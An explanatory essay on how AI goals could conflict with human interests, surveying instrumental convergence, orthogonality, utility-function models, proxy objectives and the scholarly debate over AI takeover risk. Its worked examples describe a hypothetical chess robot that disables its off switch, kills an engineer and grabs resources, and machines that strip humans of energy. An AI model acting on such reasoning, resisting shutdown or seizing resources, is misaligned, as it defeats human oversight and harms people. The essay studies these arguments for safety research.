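# Whether a machine's desires conflict with human interests, and how that conflict is modelled

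## The question and the ideas it rests on

Many arguments that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe start from a simple model in which a capable machine acts to bring about one state of the world, people want another, and the two are incompatible. The model uses tools from decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, and philosophers and computer scientists have applied it to AI since the early 2000s. Supporters believe it explains how a machine with a harmless-sounding goal could be disastrous for the people around it. Critics doubt that it describes the machines engineers build, or that a difference in goals leads to disaster as readily as the arguments require.

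The conflict in this model comes from competition for resources, not hostility. A farmer who drains a marsh to grow wheat has nothing against the frogs that live there, but they lose their home because the wheat needs the same ground. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, applied this idea to people in his chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), with the much-repeated remark that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but you are made of atoms that it can use for something else. He later put the point in economic terms, in a list of claims that the economist Bryan Caplan (2016) answered one by one. For a machine that only makes paperclips, the opportunity cost of leaving a person alive is the paperclips it could have made from the same matter.

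In everyday terms, the question is therefore when a machine's success at its own goal would deprive people of the things they need. The forum post *But why would the AI kill us* argues that even a machine indifferent to people could have reason to kill them, partly because it could put the energy in living things to other uses. The post is responding to the natural hope that such a machine would leave people alone, since it has no particular reason to go out of its way to kill them.

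### Paperclips and a chess robot

In the best-known example, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible (*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2003). He uses "superintelligence" to mean an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. The machine turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. Its programmers meant well but made a big mistake in designing its goal, and the machine has become too powerful for anyone to correct it.

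Five years later the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) made the same kind of argument about a chess-playing robot. He claimed that unless its designers took special care, even this machine would resist being turned off, break into other computers to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, spelled out the steps. The robot's goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. It can't win any games while unplugged, so it has a reason to prevent the unplugging and, if it expects the engineer to keep trying, a reason to stop the engineer permanently. More computing power, chess books and tutors would also bring more wins, so it has a reason to get money, including by robbing banks. Omohundro called such tendencies "drives", meaning that a system will act on them unless something explicitly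 contradicts them.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gave the argument its standard vocabulary. A final goal is what an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is what it wants as a means. Bostrom's "instrumental convergence thesis" holds that agents with very different final goals will share certain instrumental ones, because some things help with almost any goal. He lists survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology, and more resources. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge that willpower might resist. He noted that a great many people fill out tax returns for the sake of other things they want, though few have a drive to do so.

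In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom went further, writing that one could begin to see the outlines of an argument that the "default outcome" of building such a machine is existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparably permanent ruin. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that the book never states this argument explicitly and that Bostrom hedges most of its steps. Much of the later debate consists of attempts to fill in what Bostrom left out.

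### Desires as numbers

Filling it in requires an exact definition of a machine's desires. Gallow takes each way things could be, for all the machine is in a position to know, and calls it a world, W. The machine's desires are a function that gives each world a number, D(W). The better a world satisfies the desires, the higher its number. Economists call this a utility function. For the paperclip machine, D(W) might be the number of paperclips that W ever contains. The machine's desired state is the world with the highest number among those it could actually reach.

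The result of an act is rarely certain, so the machine has to weigh the possible results by their probabilities. If P(W) is the probability that world W comes about when the machine performs act A, the expected utility of A is the sum, over all worlds, of P(W) × D(W). A machine that maximises expected utility picks the act with the largest sum.

Some invented numbers show how this works for the chess robot. Let D(W) be the number of games it wins. If the robot leaves its off switch alone, there is an even chance that an engineer turns it off after 10 wins; otherwise it reaches 100. The expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 100 = 55. Disabling the switch takes time, so the robot wins only 80 games if it succeeds. There is also a one-in-ten chance that the engineer catches it and dismantles it before it wins any. The expected utility of disabling the switch is 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 0 = 72. Since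 72 is more than 55, the robot disables the switch.

The result depends heavily on the numbers. If the chance of a shutdown falls from 50 percent to 10, leaving the switch alone is worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 100 = 91, and the robot leaves it alone. The two options come out equal when the chance of a shutdown is about 31 percent. A reason to avoid shutdown exists in both cases, but only in the first is it strong enough to settle what the robot does. (The scale of the numbers, by contrast, makes no difference. If D gave every world ten times as many points, the robot would make the same choices.)

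Here, a system is goal-directed if its behaviour is well described as choosing what best brings about some outcome. Saying that the robot "wants" to win means only that its choices fit this description, and does not imply that it has feelings.

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, cited the expected utility theorem, a result from economics, as a reason to expect a machine's choices to fit a utility function. In his summary, an agent must behave as if it maximises expected utility or else leave itself open to exploitation. For example, a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis drives in circles, using up time and energy without ever ending up better off by her own standards. Omohundro expected self-improving machines to look for such flaws in themselves and remove them unless the repair took too many resources. Bostrom gave this consideration less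 weight in his 2012 paper, because an agent that never expects to meet anyone who would exploit its inconsistencies loses little by keeping them, and removing them takes effort. The strength of the pressure towards expected-utility behaviour therefore depends on the machine's surroundings.

Another objection concerns what the function ranks. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), an essay on a Utrecht University site, argues that a chess program's goal has meaning only inside the search space its designers gave it. The program compares board positions, and being unplugged is not one, so no amount of computing power would lead it to guard its power supply. This seems right about ordinary chess programs. Omohundro's robot differs because he stipulates that its utility function covers games won in the real world and that it can foresee what the engineer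 will do. The essay's author anticipates this reply and next considers algorithms with a wider search space. The objection does establish that a ranking of whole worlds is a substantial assumption about a machine, and that high performance at a task does not guarantee such a ranking.

Gallow also considers, but sets aside, the possibility that smarter technology will be like much existing technology, which performs tasks for people but has desires only in a loose, metaphorical sense. Whether current AI systems have desires in the stricter sense is an empirical question.

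### Two senses of "unconstrained"

Writers on this subject often describe a dangerous machine as having "unconstrained" desires. This can mean that nothing restricts what the machine wants, or that nothing but its own goal limits how it pursues what it wants.

The first idea rests on Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve a goal. That skill can serve goals as different as curing a disease and counting the grains of sand on a beach. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

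Bostrom gives several reasons to doubt that a sufficiently intelligent machine would discover what is truly good and come to want it. The philosopher David Hume held that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire, and if he was right, moral knowledge would not by itself change what the machine pursues. The thesis can survive even if Hume was wrong, because the machine might have a standing desire strong enough to override its moral beliefs. It might also be excellent at planning but lack whatever faculty grasps moral truths. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational, but the man could still be a superb planner, which is all that Bostrom's definition of intelligence requires.

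The thesis is only about what is possible. Discussing the 2014 book in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2014), John Danaher stresses the words "could be" in Bostrom's supposition that a superintelligence could be given stable and overwhelming final goals. The possible goals include good ones, and in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* Bostrom found nothing implausible in a superintelligence whose highest goal is to serve humanity and which has no wish to revolt. The thesis also doesn't imply that the goals of real machines are drawn at random from all possible goals. As Gallow observes, a machine trained for a task may well be more likely to want to perform that task than to want any one of the countless alternatives. Bostrom did argue in 2012 that a simple goal, such as calculating the decimals of pi, is probably easier to build into a machine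 than human values are, but that is a separate claim about engineering.

The second sense of "unconstrained" is about the means a machine can use. Omohundro's robot kills because its utility function gives no negative weight to murder. The robot doesn't like murder either. It judges the engineer's death, like any other event, by how many games of chess will follow.

A machine can be unconstrained in one sense and not in the other. The chess robot has a familiar goal that its makers chose, and the danger comes entirely from how it pursues that goal. A machine with a bizarre goal might do no harm if it could act only through channels that people control. There are therefore two kinds of remedy, and Omohundro recommends both. Designers can add terms to the utility function. In the example above, if D subtracts 50 points from every world in which the robot has tampered with its switch, the expected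 utility of tampering drops from 72 to 22, and the robot leaves the switch alone. People can also impose external limits through laws and enforcement, which leave the machine's desires unchanged but make harmful acts less likely to satisfy them.

A small goal does not by itself set such a limit. Bostrom considers a machine that wants only to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use further resources to check that there are 32 and that they meet the specification, then check again, gaining less certainty each time. It would keep doing this only if getting the extra resources and doing the extra checks interfered with nothing it cares about. Gallow gives the example of a machine whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources would be a mistake for this machine, because it would delay the milk.

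### The chain of claims

Yudkowsky's challenge to Caplan took the form of a numbered list, with the question of which items Caplan would deny. Caplan agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice", which is a long way from agreeing that they will destroy us. The same method helps with the wider argument. To get from a machine with desires to a catastrophe, one needs roughly six claims:

1. **The machine's desires differ from ours.** It ranks possible worlds in a different order.
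2. **The desires conflict.** No feasible world satisfies both sides as fully as each could manage alone. This does not follow from the first claim, since a robot that wants to play chess and an owner who wants a quiet house can both get their way.
3. **The machine has reason to seek power**, meaning the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes.
4. **Its power costs humans theirs.** More for the machine leaves less for people.
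5. **The machine acts on that reason**, although it may have other options, such as trade or cooperation, and people may be able to stop it.
6. **The result is catastrophic.** Humanity dies out, or it permanently loses the ability to decide its own future.

Bostrom's two named theses bear mainly on the first and third claims. In a post on Philosophical Disquisitions (2012), Danaher wrote that Bostrom's article also relies on a thesis it leaves implicit.

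The third claim is also ambiguous. Gallow argues that when people say a machine "will be incentivised" to get power, they conflate the claim that power would be useful to the machine if it had it with the claim that it would be rational for the machine to pursue it. Only the second claim has implications for behaviour. Gallow says that being a billionaire would help him with many of his aims, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the money less than the time it would take and he might fail anyway. Some people have replied that gaining power would have few downsides for a superintelligence. He answers that a downside is something an agent does not want, so anyone who assumes there would be few is already assuming something about the machine's desires. Several mathematical results address how many possible desires favour gaining power.

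On the fifth claim, Bostrom warns in his 2012 paper that a machine's good behaviour may not be evidence of good will. Suppose a machine built to calculate pi finds that cooperating with people is the best way to get more decimals. It will cooperate, but if its situation changes so that it expects more decimals from destroying humanity than from working with it, its behaviour will change too. Bostrom adds in a note that humans might be threats to such a machine and certainly are physical resources. The passage describes only what the machine would do in that situation; how likely the situation is to arise is a separate question.

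The argument works only if all six claims are true, so moderate doubts about each one add up. Someone who gives each claim a 90 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all six together about a 53 percent chance. At 70 percent each, the chance is about 12 percent.

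## When different desires become conflicting desires

The second claim in the chain is that the machine's desires conflict with ours. Testing it requires two rankings of the same states. D(W) is still the number that the machine's desires give a world W, and H(W) is the number that a human's desires give it. Both rankings cover the feasible states, which are the worlds that the two agents could bring about with their resources.

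An agent's maximum is the highest number it could reach if it alone decided what happened. Two agents' desires conflict when no feasible state gives both of them their maximum.

The desires of two agents can be related in four ways. They are identical if both agents rank all the states in the same order. They are different but compatible if the rankings differ somewhere, but at least one feasible state is at the top of both. They partly conflict if no feasible state is at the top of both, but some changes would help one agent without hurting the other. They are strictly opposed if any change that helps one agent hurts the other, as with two chess players who care only about the result of their match.

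People with similar tastes can still have different desires. Two buyers who love the same house may agree about everything that makes a house good, but each would rather own it herself than have the other own it.

In economics, the Pareto frontier is the set of feasible states that can't be improved for one agent without making the other worse off. If the desires are compatible, the frontier contains only states that give both agents their maximum, since moving to one of these from any other state helps at least one agent and hurts neither. If the desires conflict, the frontier runs from the human's favourite state to the machine's, and any move along it that helps one agent hurts the other. If the desires are strictly opposed, every feasible state is on the frontier.

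Kıbrıs (2008), in a survey of bargaining theory, traces this way of modelling two parties to a 1950 paper by the mathematician John Nash. *Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions* describes the two parts of Nash's model as the combinations of utility the parties could reach by cooperating and the combination they end up with if they fail to cooperate. The set of feasible states is enough to determine whether the parties have a conflict, but what happens if they fail to cooperate matters for how they deal with it.

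### A hundred units of energy

Suppose that a human and a machine have 100 units of energy between them and care only about how much each receives. Sixty units are enough for the human, so H(W) rises by one with each unit she gets up to 60 and then stays there. The table compares three machines she might face.

| What the machine wants | Total wanted | Shortage | The machine's favourite split | Conflict? |
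|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 units | 90 | None | Any that gives it at least 30 | No |
| 70 units | 130 | 30 | Any that gives it at least 70 | Yes |
| Every unit it can get | No limit | At any supply | All 100 for itself | Yes |

The first machine and the human have different desires. The machine would rather get 30 units and leave her none than get none and leave her 60, while she prefers the second outcome. But giving her 60 units and the machine 30 gives both their maximum, with 10 units left over.

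The human and the second machine cannot both get all they want. If the human takes her 60 units, the machine gets 40, and if the machine takes its 70, she gets 30. Her first 30 units and the machine's first 40 are therefore undisputed. The two compete only for the remaining 30, so this is a partial conflict. Giving the human 80 units and the machine 20, for instance, would be wasteful, because the machine could use 20 of her units and she would not miss them.

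The third machine always prefers to receive more units of energy, so its favourite split leaves the human with nothing. The two are rivals for all 60 of the units she wants. A machine that also gave some weight to her welfare might rank the splits differently. The two are still not strictly opposed, because neither gains if energy is wasted. They would be if the human also wanted every unit and they always used all 100.

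If a finite amount would satisfy each agent, their desires conflict only when the two amounts add up to more than the supply. A new power station that raised the supply to 130 units would end the dispute with the second machine, but no finite supply would end the dispute with the third, because it would want any added energy too.

The definition covers whether desires conflict but not how much, which can vary enormously. If there are 100 units and the third machine leaves the human her 60, it gives up 60 percent of what it could have had. With 1,000 units it gives up 6 percent, and with a million, less than a hundredth of one percent. The desires conflict in all three cases, but in the last case the machine has much less to gain by taking the human's share. Whether the two would bargain or fight over a shortage is a separate question.

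### Red things and cubes

The energy example leaves out what the agents want the energy for, which can matter. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022), who writes for the research group AI Impacts, imagines one person who wants all things to be red and another who wants all things to be cubes. The two are probably at odds if each project might fail for lack of energy, even though everything could be a red cube.

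Two desires can conflict because of their content or because there aren't enough resources to satisfy both. Suppose one person wants everything to be red and another wants everything to be a cube. A thing can be both, so these desires conflict only if resources are short. If painting everything takes 50 units of energy and cutting everything into cubes takes 45, then 100 units is enough for both. If each takes 60, then 100 units is 20 too few, and more energy would resolve the conflict. More energy wouldn't help if the second person wanted everything to be blue, because a thing can't be both red and blue all over.

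The word "might" in Grace's example matters because an agent that maximises expected utility cares about its chance of success. Suppose the machine that needed 30 units has a one-in-ten chance of needing 50. If the human takes 60 units, the machine has 40 and a 90 percent chance of success. It would be certain to succeed with 50 units, so it now prefers 50. The human and the machine now want 110 units in total, so desires that seemed compatible conflict over 10 units. Bostrom's machine that keeps checking its 32 paperclips is an extreme version of this.

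Grace argues that many utility functions would put a machine in serious conflict with anyone else who needs resources. Her exceptions are functions that are easy to satisfy and functions that only cover the near future. A person who cares most about winning her current timed chess game should not spend the time gathering resources to invest in better chess. Likewise, a machine that wants every unit of energy but only cares about this week can use only what its equipment can absorb in that time, so a finite amount is enough.

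It is unclear how common such short horizons would be. Grace observes that people often have goals for years ahead but rarely for a century ahead, so the economic incentive to train machines with very long-term goals might be limited. But she acknowledges that training machines for short-term goals might give them long-term ones anyway.

### Whose interests, and which ones

The model so far has a single human with a single ranking. If a second human also needs 60 units, the two together need 120, which exceeds the 100 available even without a machine. A machine that serves the first human perfectly will get her 60 units and leave her neighbour with 40. Its desires are compatible with the first human's but conflict with the second's, so there is no single answer to whether they conflict with "human interests".

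*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes between two kinds of alignment. A system has "direct alignment" if its goals are consistent with those of its operator, and "social alignment" if they are consistent with the broader goals of society, taking into account everyone it affects. In one example, a man named Mark develops a recommendation model to maximise engagement on a social network. He learns that it greatly increases political polarisation but leaves it running. The system does what Mark wants, and the conflict is between Mark and the people harmed by the polarisation.

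To apply the two-agent model to a whole society, H(W) would have to combine the desires of all its members. Korinek and Balwit call this an ideal that is unattainable in practice and propose using a partial ordering, which ranks some pairs of states and leaves others open. In the energy example, everyone can agree that using the energy is better than wasting it, even if they can't agree on who should get the last 20 units. A machine that wastes energy then clearly acts against the shared ranking, while one that favours one neighbour over the other may not.

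Human disagreement also affects how close a machine's values need to be to ours. Grace argues that human values are a region rather than a single point, since people would probably still differ somewhat however long they reflected. If a machine's values fall inside that region, a future it chooses should be no worse for you, on average, than one other humans choose. She admits that this could still be a huge loss if you would have done much better than other people by your own standards. She concludes that imperfect alignment does not necessarily lead to doom, and that nobody knows how close a machine's values must be to avoid it.

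A person's interests can also differ from what she currently wants. Suppose the human asks for 75 units because she hasn't noticed that her boiler leaks, and 60 would keep her just as warm if someone fixed it. Her request and the 30 units the machine needs exceed the supply by 5 units, but there is enough for both if we count her interests instead of her wants. Her wants can also understate her interests, for example if she is content with 60 units today and doesn't know how cold next winter will be.

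Korinek and Balwit list several things one could align a machine with, including a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences (those her choices show), informed preferences, interests and values. H(W) could stand for any of these, and whether a conflict exists can depend on which one is chosen. They also warn that people pursue several values at once, that the tensions between those values change over time, and that people may behave in ways that fit no utility function. For such a person, H(W) is at best an approximation.

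### Scoring a whole population

*Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) adapts an earlier model of controversy in human populations to measure conflict separately for each matter that people and machines care about. It divides life into "problem areas", such as grocery shopping. In each area an agent, human or machine, has at most one goal, and a weight between 0 and 1 for how much the area matters to it. Every pair of goals has a conflict value c, from 0 for fully compatible to 1 for mutually exclusive.

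The score for two agents in one area is c × √(w₁ × w₂), where w₁ and w₂ are their weights. If either agent doesn't care about the area, its weight is zero and so is the score. Averaging the score over all pairs of agents gives the population's misalignment in that area, and averaging over the areas gives an overall figure.

One case from Kierans and colleagues involves a customer, a large retailer and the retailer's recommender system. In food shopping, the customer wants convenience at a low price, the retailer wants profit and the system maximises the value of each checkout. These goals hardly clash, and the researchers give every pair a conflict value of 0.1. In household goods, the customer wants to avoid impulse buying, while the retailer wants to move inventory and the system still maximises checkout value. The customer and the system now have a conflict value of 0.9. Their weights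 are 0.6 and 1, so this pair scores 0.9 × √0.6, or about 0.70. The customer and the retailer score about 0.32, and the retailer and its system about 0.25.

Averaging the pairs gives 0.42 for household goods, compared with 0.09 for food and 0.26 overall. With the same goal, the system is nearly aligned with the customer when she orders groceries but badly misaligned when it tempts her late at night with holiday items on clearance. A single answer to whether their desires conflict would leave out this difference.

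Because the overall score is an average, it can be low even when someone's life is at stake. In their other case, about a driverless car and a pedestrian, they use eight areas, from hitting a pedestrian to failing to yield, and most have low weights. By their formula, one car and one pedestrian whose goals conflicted completely would score about 0.70 on pedestrian collisions but only about 0.21 overall.

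The conflict values are also inputs. Kierans and colleagues chose 0.9 for the customer and the recommender rather than deriving it from something like a supply of energy. Their score organises judgments about who conflicts with whom, and its reliability depends on those judgments. They acknowledge that the model describes a single moment and leaves out power relations between agents. This omission is serious for the argument about catastrophe, because a shopping recommender and a superintelligence could receive the same score.

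### Will AI and human goals conflict?

Whether advanced machines will have desires that conflict with human interests depends on what their makers build. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue in *AI Survival Stories* that we should expect conflict. They say that even "AI indifference" would be enough to avoid disaster, meaning that humanity could survive alongside extremely powerful machines that had no reason to destroy it, perhaps because they cared only about obscure mathematics or left to explore space. But they doubt that we will get machines like these.

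Part of their case concerns final goals. AI companies hope to sell artificial workers to businesses, and a good worker has to promote its employer's success. Businesses already conflict with one another, often in contests where one side loses at least as much as the other gains. AI companies will therefore design machines that reliably favour some humans over others. In terms of the two-agent model, the machine adopts its employer's ranking and so has the same conflicts as its employer.

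The rest of the argument concerns means. Computing takes large amounts of physical resources, and Cappelen and colleagues expect more capable machines to compete with people for more of them. Humans also intend to stay in control of the machines they build, and even a machine with no final goal concerning humans may resist this, they argue. They don't think indifference would last either. If a group of machines left Earth without harming anyone, the companies would go back to building machines they could exploit. They allow that competition for resources might ease if humans and machines spread to many planets, much as a larger supply ended the dispute with the second machine.

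The argument from artificial workers makes some conflict likely, but mostly between groups of humans, each supported by machines. The argument from resources is closer to the simple model and has the same gap. It shows that machines use scarce energy, but not whether they will be like the machine that needs 30 units, the one that needs 70 or the one that wants everything.

Svarc argues in a published reply, *Defending Alignment*, that conflicting goals do not lead to destruction without some further mechanism. He compares machines with nation-states, which plan for the long term, favour their own citizens and come into serious conflict with other people. Those facts alone give us little reason to think that states will destroy humanity. Anyone making that case would have to describe how it would happen, for example by pointing to nuclear weapons and the psychology of the people who control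 them.

Svarc makes a similar point about the pursuit of power. A father needs some money and influence to look after his children, but it doesn't follow that he should always seek more. A machine could likewise seek some power without seeking so much that it ruins people. More capable machines might also have more complicated goals, which could include deferring to humans or avoiding violence. He argues that Cappelen and colleagues need a much stronger claim, namely that for a wide range of plausible goals, a machine's best chance of getting what it wants overall is to pursue power even if this destroys humanity. He finds no defence of that claim in their paper.

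Cappelen and colleagues answered him in *Responses to Critics* (2025). They are sympathetic to both points, and say they meant only to lower the estimated probability that alignment succeeds. But they see two weaknesses in the comparison with states. First, states keep the peace partly through deterrence, which requires the parties to be roughly comparable in power, and humans may have no way to deter vastly stronger machines. Second, Cappelen and colleagues are considering a period of thousands of years, over which they think states too pose a serious risk of extinction-level catastrophe.

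The two sides therefore disagree less than it first appears. Svarc accepts that some of a machine's goals could be in tension with ours, and objects mainly to the step from conflict to destruction. Conflict as defined here is also very common, since two neighbours who each want 60 of the 100 units meet the definition. It is weak evidence of catastrophe unless one also knows how much is in dispute and how powerful each party is.

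In the same reply, Cappelen and colleagues suggest that people could make the conflict worse by treating machines badly. If people constantly destroyed and replaced machines, took the products of their labour and frustrated most of their goals, a machine's desire for self-preservation would be more likely to lead to catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues divide this worry into three probabilities: that the machine seeks power and self-preservation, that people treat it very badly, and that a catastrophe occurs if both happen. They give no figures, and say it is enough for their purposes if the result lowers the chance that alignment succeeds by a few percentage points.

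## How a machine can harm what it has no desire about

A machine can also badly damage things that its desires do not cover. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a well-known AI textbook, described this problem in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), a comment for the website Edge. He considered a system that optimises a function of many variables although its objective depends on only some of them. Such a system, he wrote, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may find the result highly undesirable. He compared this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

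Russell calls the variables unconstrained because the objective gives no reason to keep them at any particular value. Suppose a machine divides 100 tonnes of water a day between a steelworks and a village, and its only objective is to make steel. It has no preference for a dry village, but water sent to the village can't be used to make steel, so the plan that makes the most steel sends the village nothing. Russell says "often" because the machine pushes a variable to an extreme only if doing so helps with the objective. It has no reason to pick an extreme colour for the steelworks' front door, for example, because the colour doesn't affect how much steel it makes.

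Another passage of the comment, quoted in AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk*, attributes the danger to a machine's ability to make high-quality decisions, not to emergent consciousness. The better a water manager is at its job, the more likely it is to work out how to divert the village's supply.

### When a goal leaves things out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out mathematically when this kind of neglect is harmful. In their model, a human cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point she can have more of one only by giving up some of another. She has to work through a robot, and can give it only a proxy, which is a description that leaves out some of the attributes. The robot then scores as high on the proxy as the limits allow.

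One example is a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Their utility is the sum of these four quantities. Because users' attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four quantities can total at most 100. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, and the designers tell the system only about revenue and engagement.

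In an invented example, revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the total rises to its maximum of 20, when all four stand at 5. But the proxy is then only 10, so the system carries on until revenue and engagement reach about 7.1 each and the other two are at zero. Anyone watching only the proxy would have seen it rise steadily to 14.1, but the designers' total is now also 14.1, down from 16 at the start.

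Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the robot could lower it and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. The lowest possible value may be tolerable, so this is not always a disaster.

The human's utility is certain to fall below any chosen level, whatever the proxy includes, if two conditions hold. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or bad by her standards. Second, at least one attribute the proxy leaves out must be able to fall far enough. The loss in the recommender example was modest because I set the floor at zero. A much lower floor would have allowed a much bigger loss.

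The first condition holds, for example, when each attribute contributes separately to the person's utility and each additional unit of resources used on it helps her less than the last. Human needs seem to be like this, as no amount of music makes up for having no water. But the condition fails if she always values a unit of one good at 2 and a unit of another at 1, and both take the same resources to produce. A robot that knows only about the first good then helps her with every unit of resources it shifts to that good, however little of the second remains.

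Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove results about remedies. One remedy is to have the robot hold every unmentioned attribute at its starting value, so that any rise in the proxy is a real gain for the human. This can be very restrictive. In the recommender example, keeping diversity and well-being at 7 would leave no resources for improving anything else. It is also hard to keep a robot from affecting a large set of attributes that nobody has listed.

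Another remedy is for the human to check on the robot regularly and either change the proxy or switch the robot off. Checks alone don't guarantee a good outcome, because the robot might do enormous damage for a tiny gain before the first one. They work better if the robot sacrifices something only when it puts the freed resources into the proxy. The human can then choose a proxy made up of whatever would benefit her most at the moment, and revise it as the world changes. The recommender's designers would start with revenue and engagement and stop when all four numbers reached 5. The robot must also change the world slowly compared with the human's reactions, and it must not prevent her from changing its goal. In theory, combining the two remedies leads to the best state for the human, but it requires both sets of assumptions.

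*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) gives a more pessimistic view of stopping in time. Goodhart's law says that a measure tends to stop tracking what people want from it once they optimise it hard. The paper argues that even a perfectly written objective would not prevent this, because training data are finite and training finds only an approximate solution. Under strong optimisation, it argues, the resulting gap could plausibly, by default, make true utility fall without limit, and nobody can tell in advance when the fall will begin. It therefore calls for a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose systems. Regular checks don't require a forecast of that turning point, but they do require a human who can tell at each check what matters most to her.

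### A region the machine does not care about

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models a machine whose goals may have nothing to do with people. The model divides the universe into regions. The machine can act in each region, and its actions may use up resources or produce new ones that it can spend anywhere. It places a value on the final state of each region and picks the plan with the highest total. It is indifferent to a region if nothing that happens there changes this total.

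Suppose people live in a region to which the machine is indifferent. Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the term "cheap lunch" for a course of action that may need resources to start but eventually produces more than it used, as solar panels generate more energy than it takes to make them. If the human region contains a cheap lunch that is compatible with a best plan for the rest of the universe, at least one best plan includes taking it. The machine might still leave the region alone, since another plan may score just as well. But if the extra resources allow a better result elsewhere than the machine could achieve without them, every best plan involves taking resources from the human region.

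A machine that is indifferent to the human region has no reason to take resources from it that it can't use, or that take more to extract than they yield. A machine that cares somewhat about the region will still take resources from it if the improvement they allow elsewhere matters more to the machine than anything that could happen in the region.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy "Bit Universe". Each region contains a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or a spent X. Burning a 0 or a 1 turns it into an X and yields one unit of energy, enough to turn a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. The machine wants 1s, but it can value them more in some regions than in others.

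Suppose the machine's favourite region has four 0s and the human region has four 1s. Each 1 in the favourite region is worth 1 point to the machine. If the machine leaves the human region alone, it has to burn two of its own 0s to turn the other two into 1s, which gives it 2 points. If it burns the four human bits, it can turn all four of its own into 1s and get 4 points. A machine that is indifferent to the human region burns them. So does a machine that values each human 1 at 0.4 points, since sparing them gives a total of 3.6. At 0.6 points each, sparing them gives 4.4, so the machine leaves them alone.

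The people may still not get what they want. If they prefer a pattern that includes some 0s, a machine that values 1s in their region will change those 0s or burn them for fuel. Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect human preferences to be complicated and independent of the machine's, so they think a machine optimising the human region by its own standards would probably not satisfy those preferences.

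The physicist Frank Tipler suggested that resources are so abundant that powerful machines would leave humanity alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that a machine could take the resources in space and Earth's as well. Anyone who claims it would spare Earth has to show that it would lose more than it gained by stripping the planet. They find this implausible, because an average square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day and carries about 100 million joules of chemical energy in living matter. These figures measure the energy available, but not what the machine might lose in taking it, for example through delays or human resistance. The machine in the model also finds the best of all feasible plans, and they acknowledge that the results may have little bearing on the plans a more limited algorithm would find.

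### How much concern is enough

In the Bit Universe, raising the machine's concern from 0.4 to 0.6 saved the human region completely. The same can happen in the earlier example with 100 units of energy, of which the human wants 60. Let m be the energy the machine gets and h the energy she gets, up to 60. The machine tries to maximise m + w × h, where w is the weight it gives to her energy compared with its own.

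If w is below 1, each unit is worth more to the machine in its own hands, so it leaves her nothing. If w is above 1, it leaves her all 60. Raising w from 0 to 0.99 does nothing for her, and raising it from 0.99 to 1.01 gives her everything she wants. (At exactly 1, the machine is indifferent between the splits that waste no energy.)

Suppose the machine maximises log m + w × log h instead, and the human wants every unit she can get. Because of the logarithm, each additional unit the machine keeps adds less to its score than the one before, so it eventually scores higher by giving the next one to her. The best split gives her 100 × w / (1 + w) units. The table compares the two machines when the human wants every unit.

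| Weight w on the human's energy | Left by the machine that maximises m + w × h | Left by the machine that maximises log m + w × log h |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | about 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | about 33 |
| 0.99 | 0 | just under 50 |
| 1.01 | 100 | just over 50 |
| 2 | 100 | about 67 |

With the logarithmic machine, a small change in w makes only a small difference, but a small concern for the person still gives her little. At a weight of 0.01 she gets about 1 unit, which would leave someone who needs 60 in desperate trouble.

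More energy would help her only with the logarithmic machine. If the supply were 6,060 units, that machine would leave her 60 even at a weight of 0.01. The other machine would leave her nothing even at a weight of 0.99, whatever the supply.

The logarithm makes the machine somewhat generous, because log h falls without limit as h approaches zero, which makes leaving her with nothing infinitely bad. Using log(1 + m) and log(1 + h) instead removes this effect. At a weight of 0.01, the machine then leaves her only about 0.01 units out of 100, but about 59 out of 6,060. Whether a machine that cares a little about people would leave them enough to live on therefore depends on the supply and on how quickly its other desires level off.

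### Is human value fragile?

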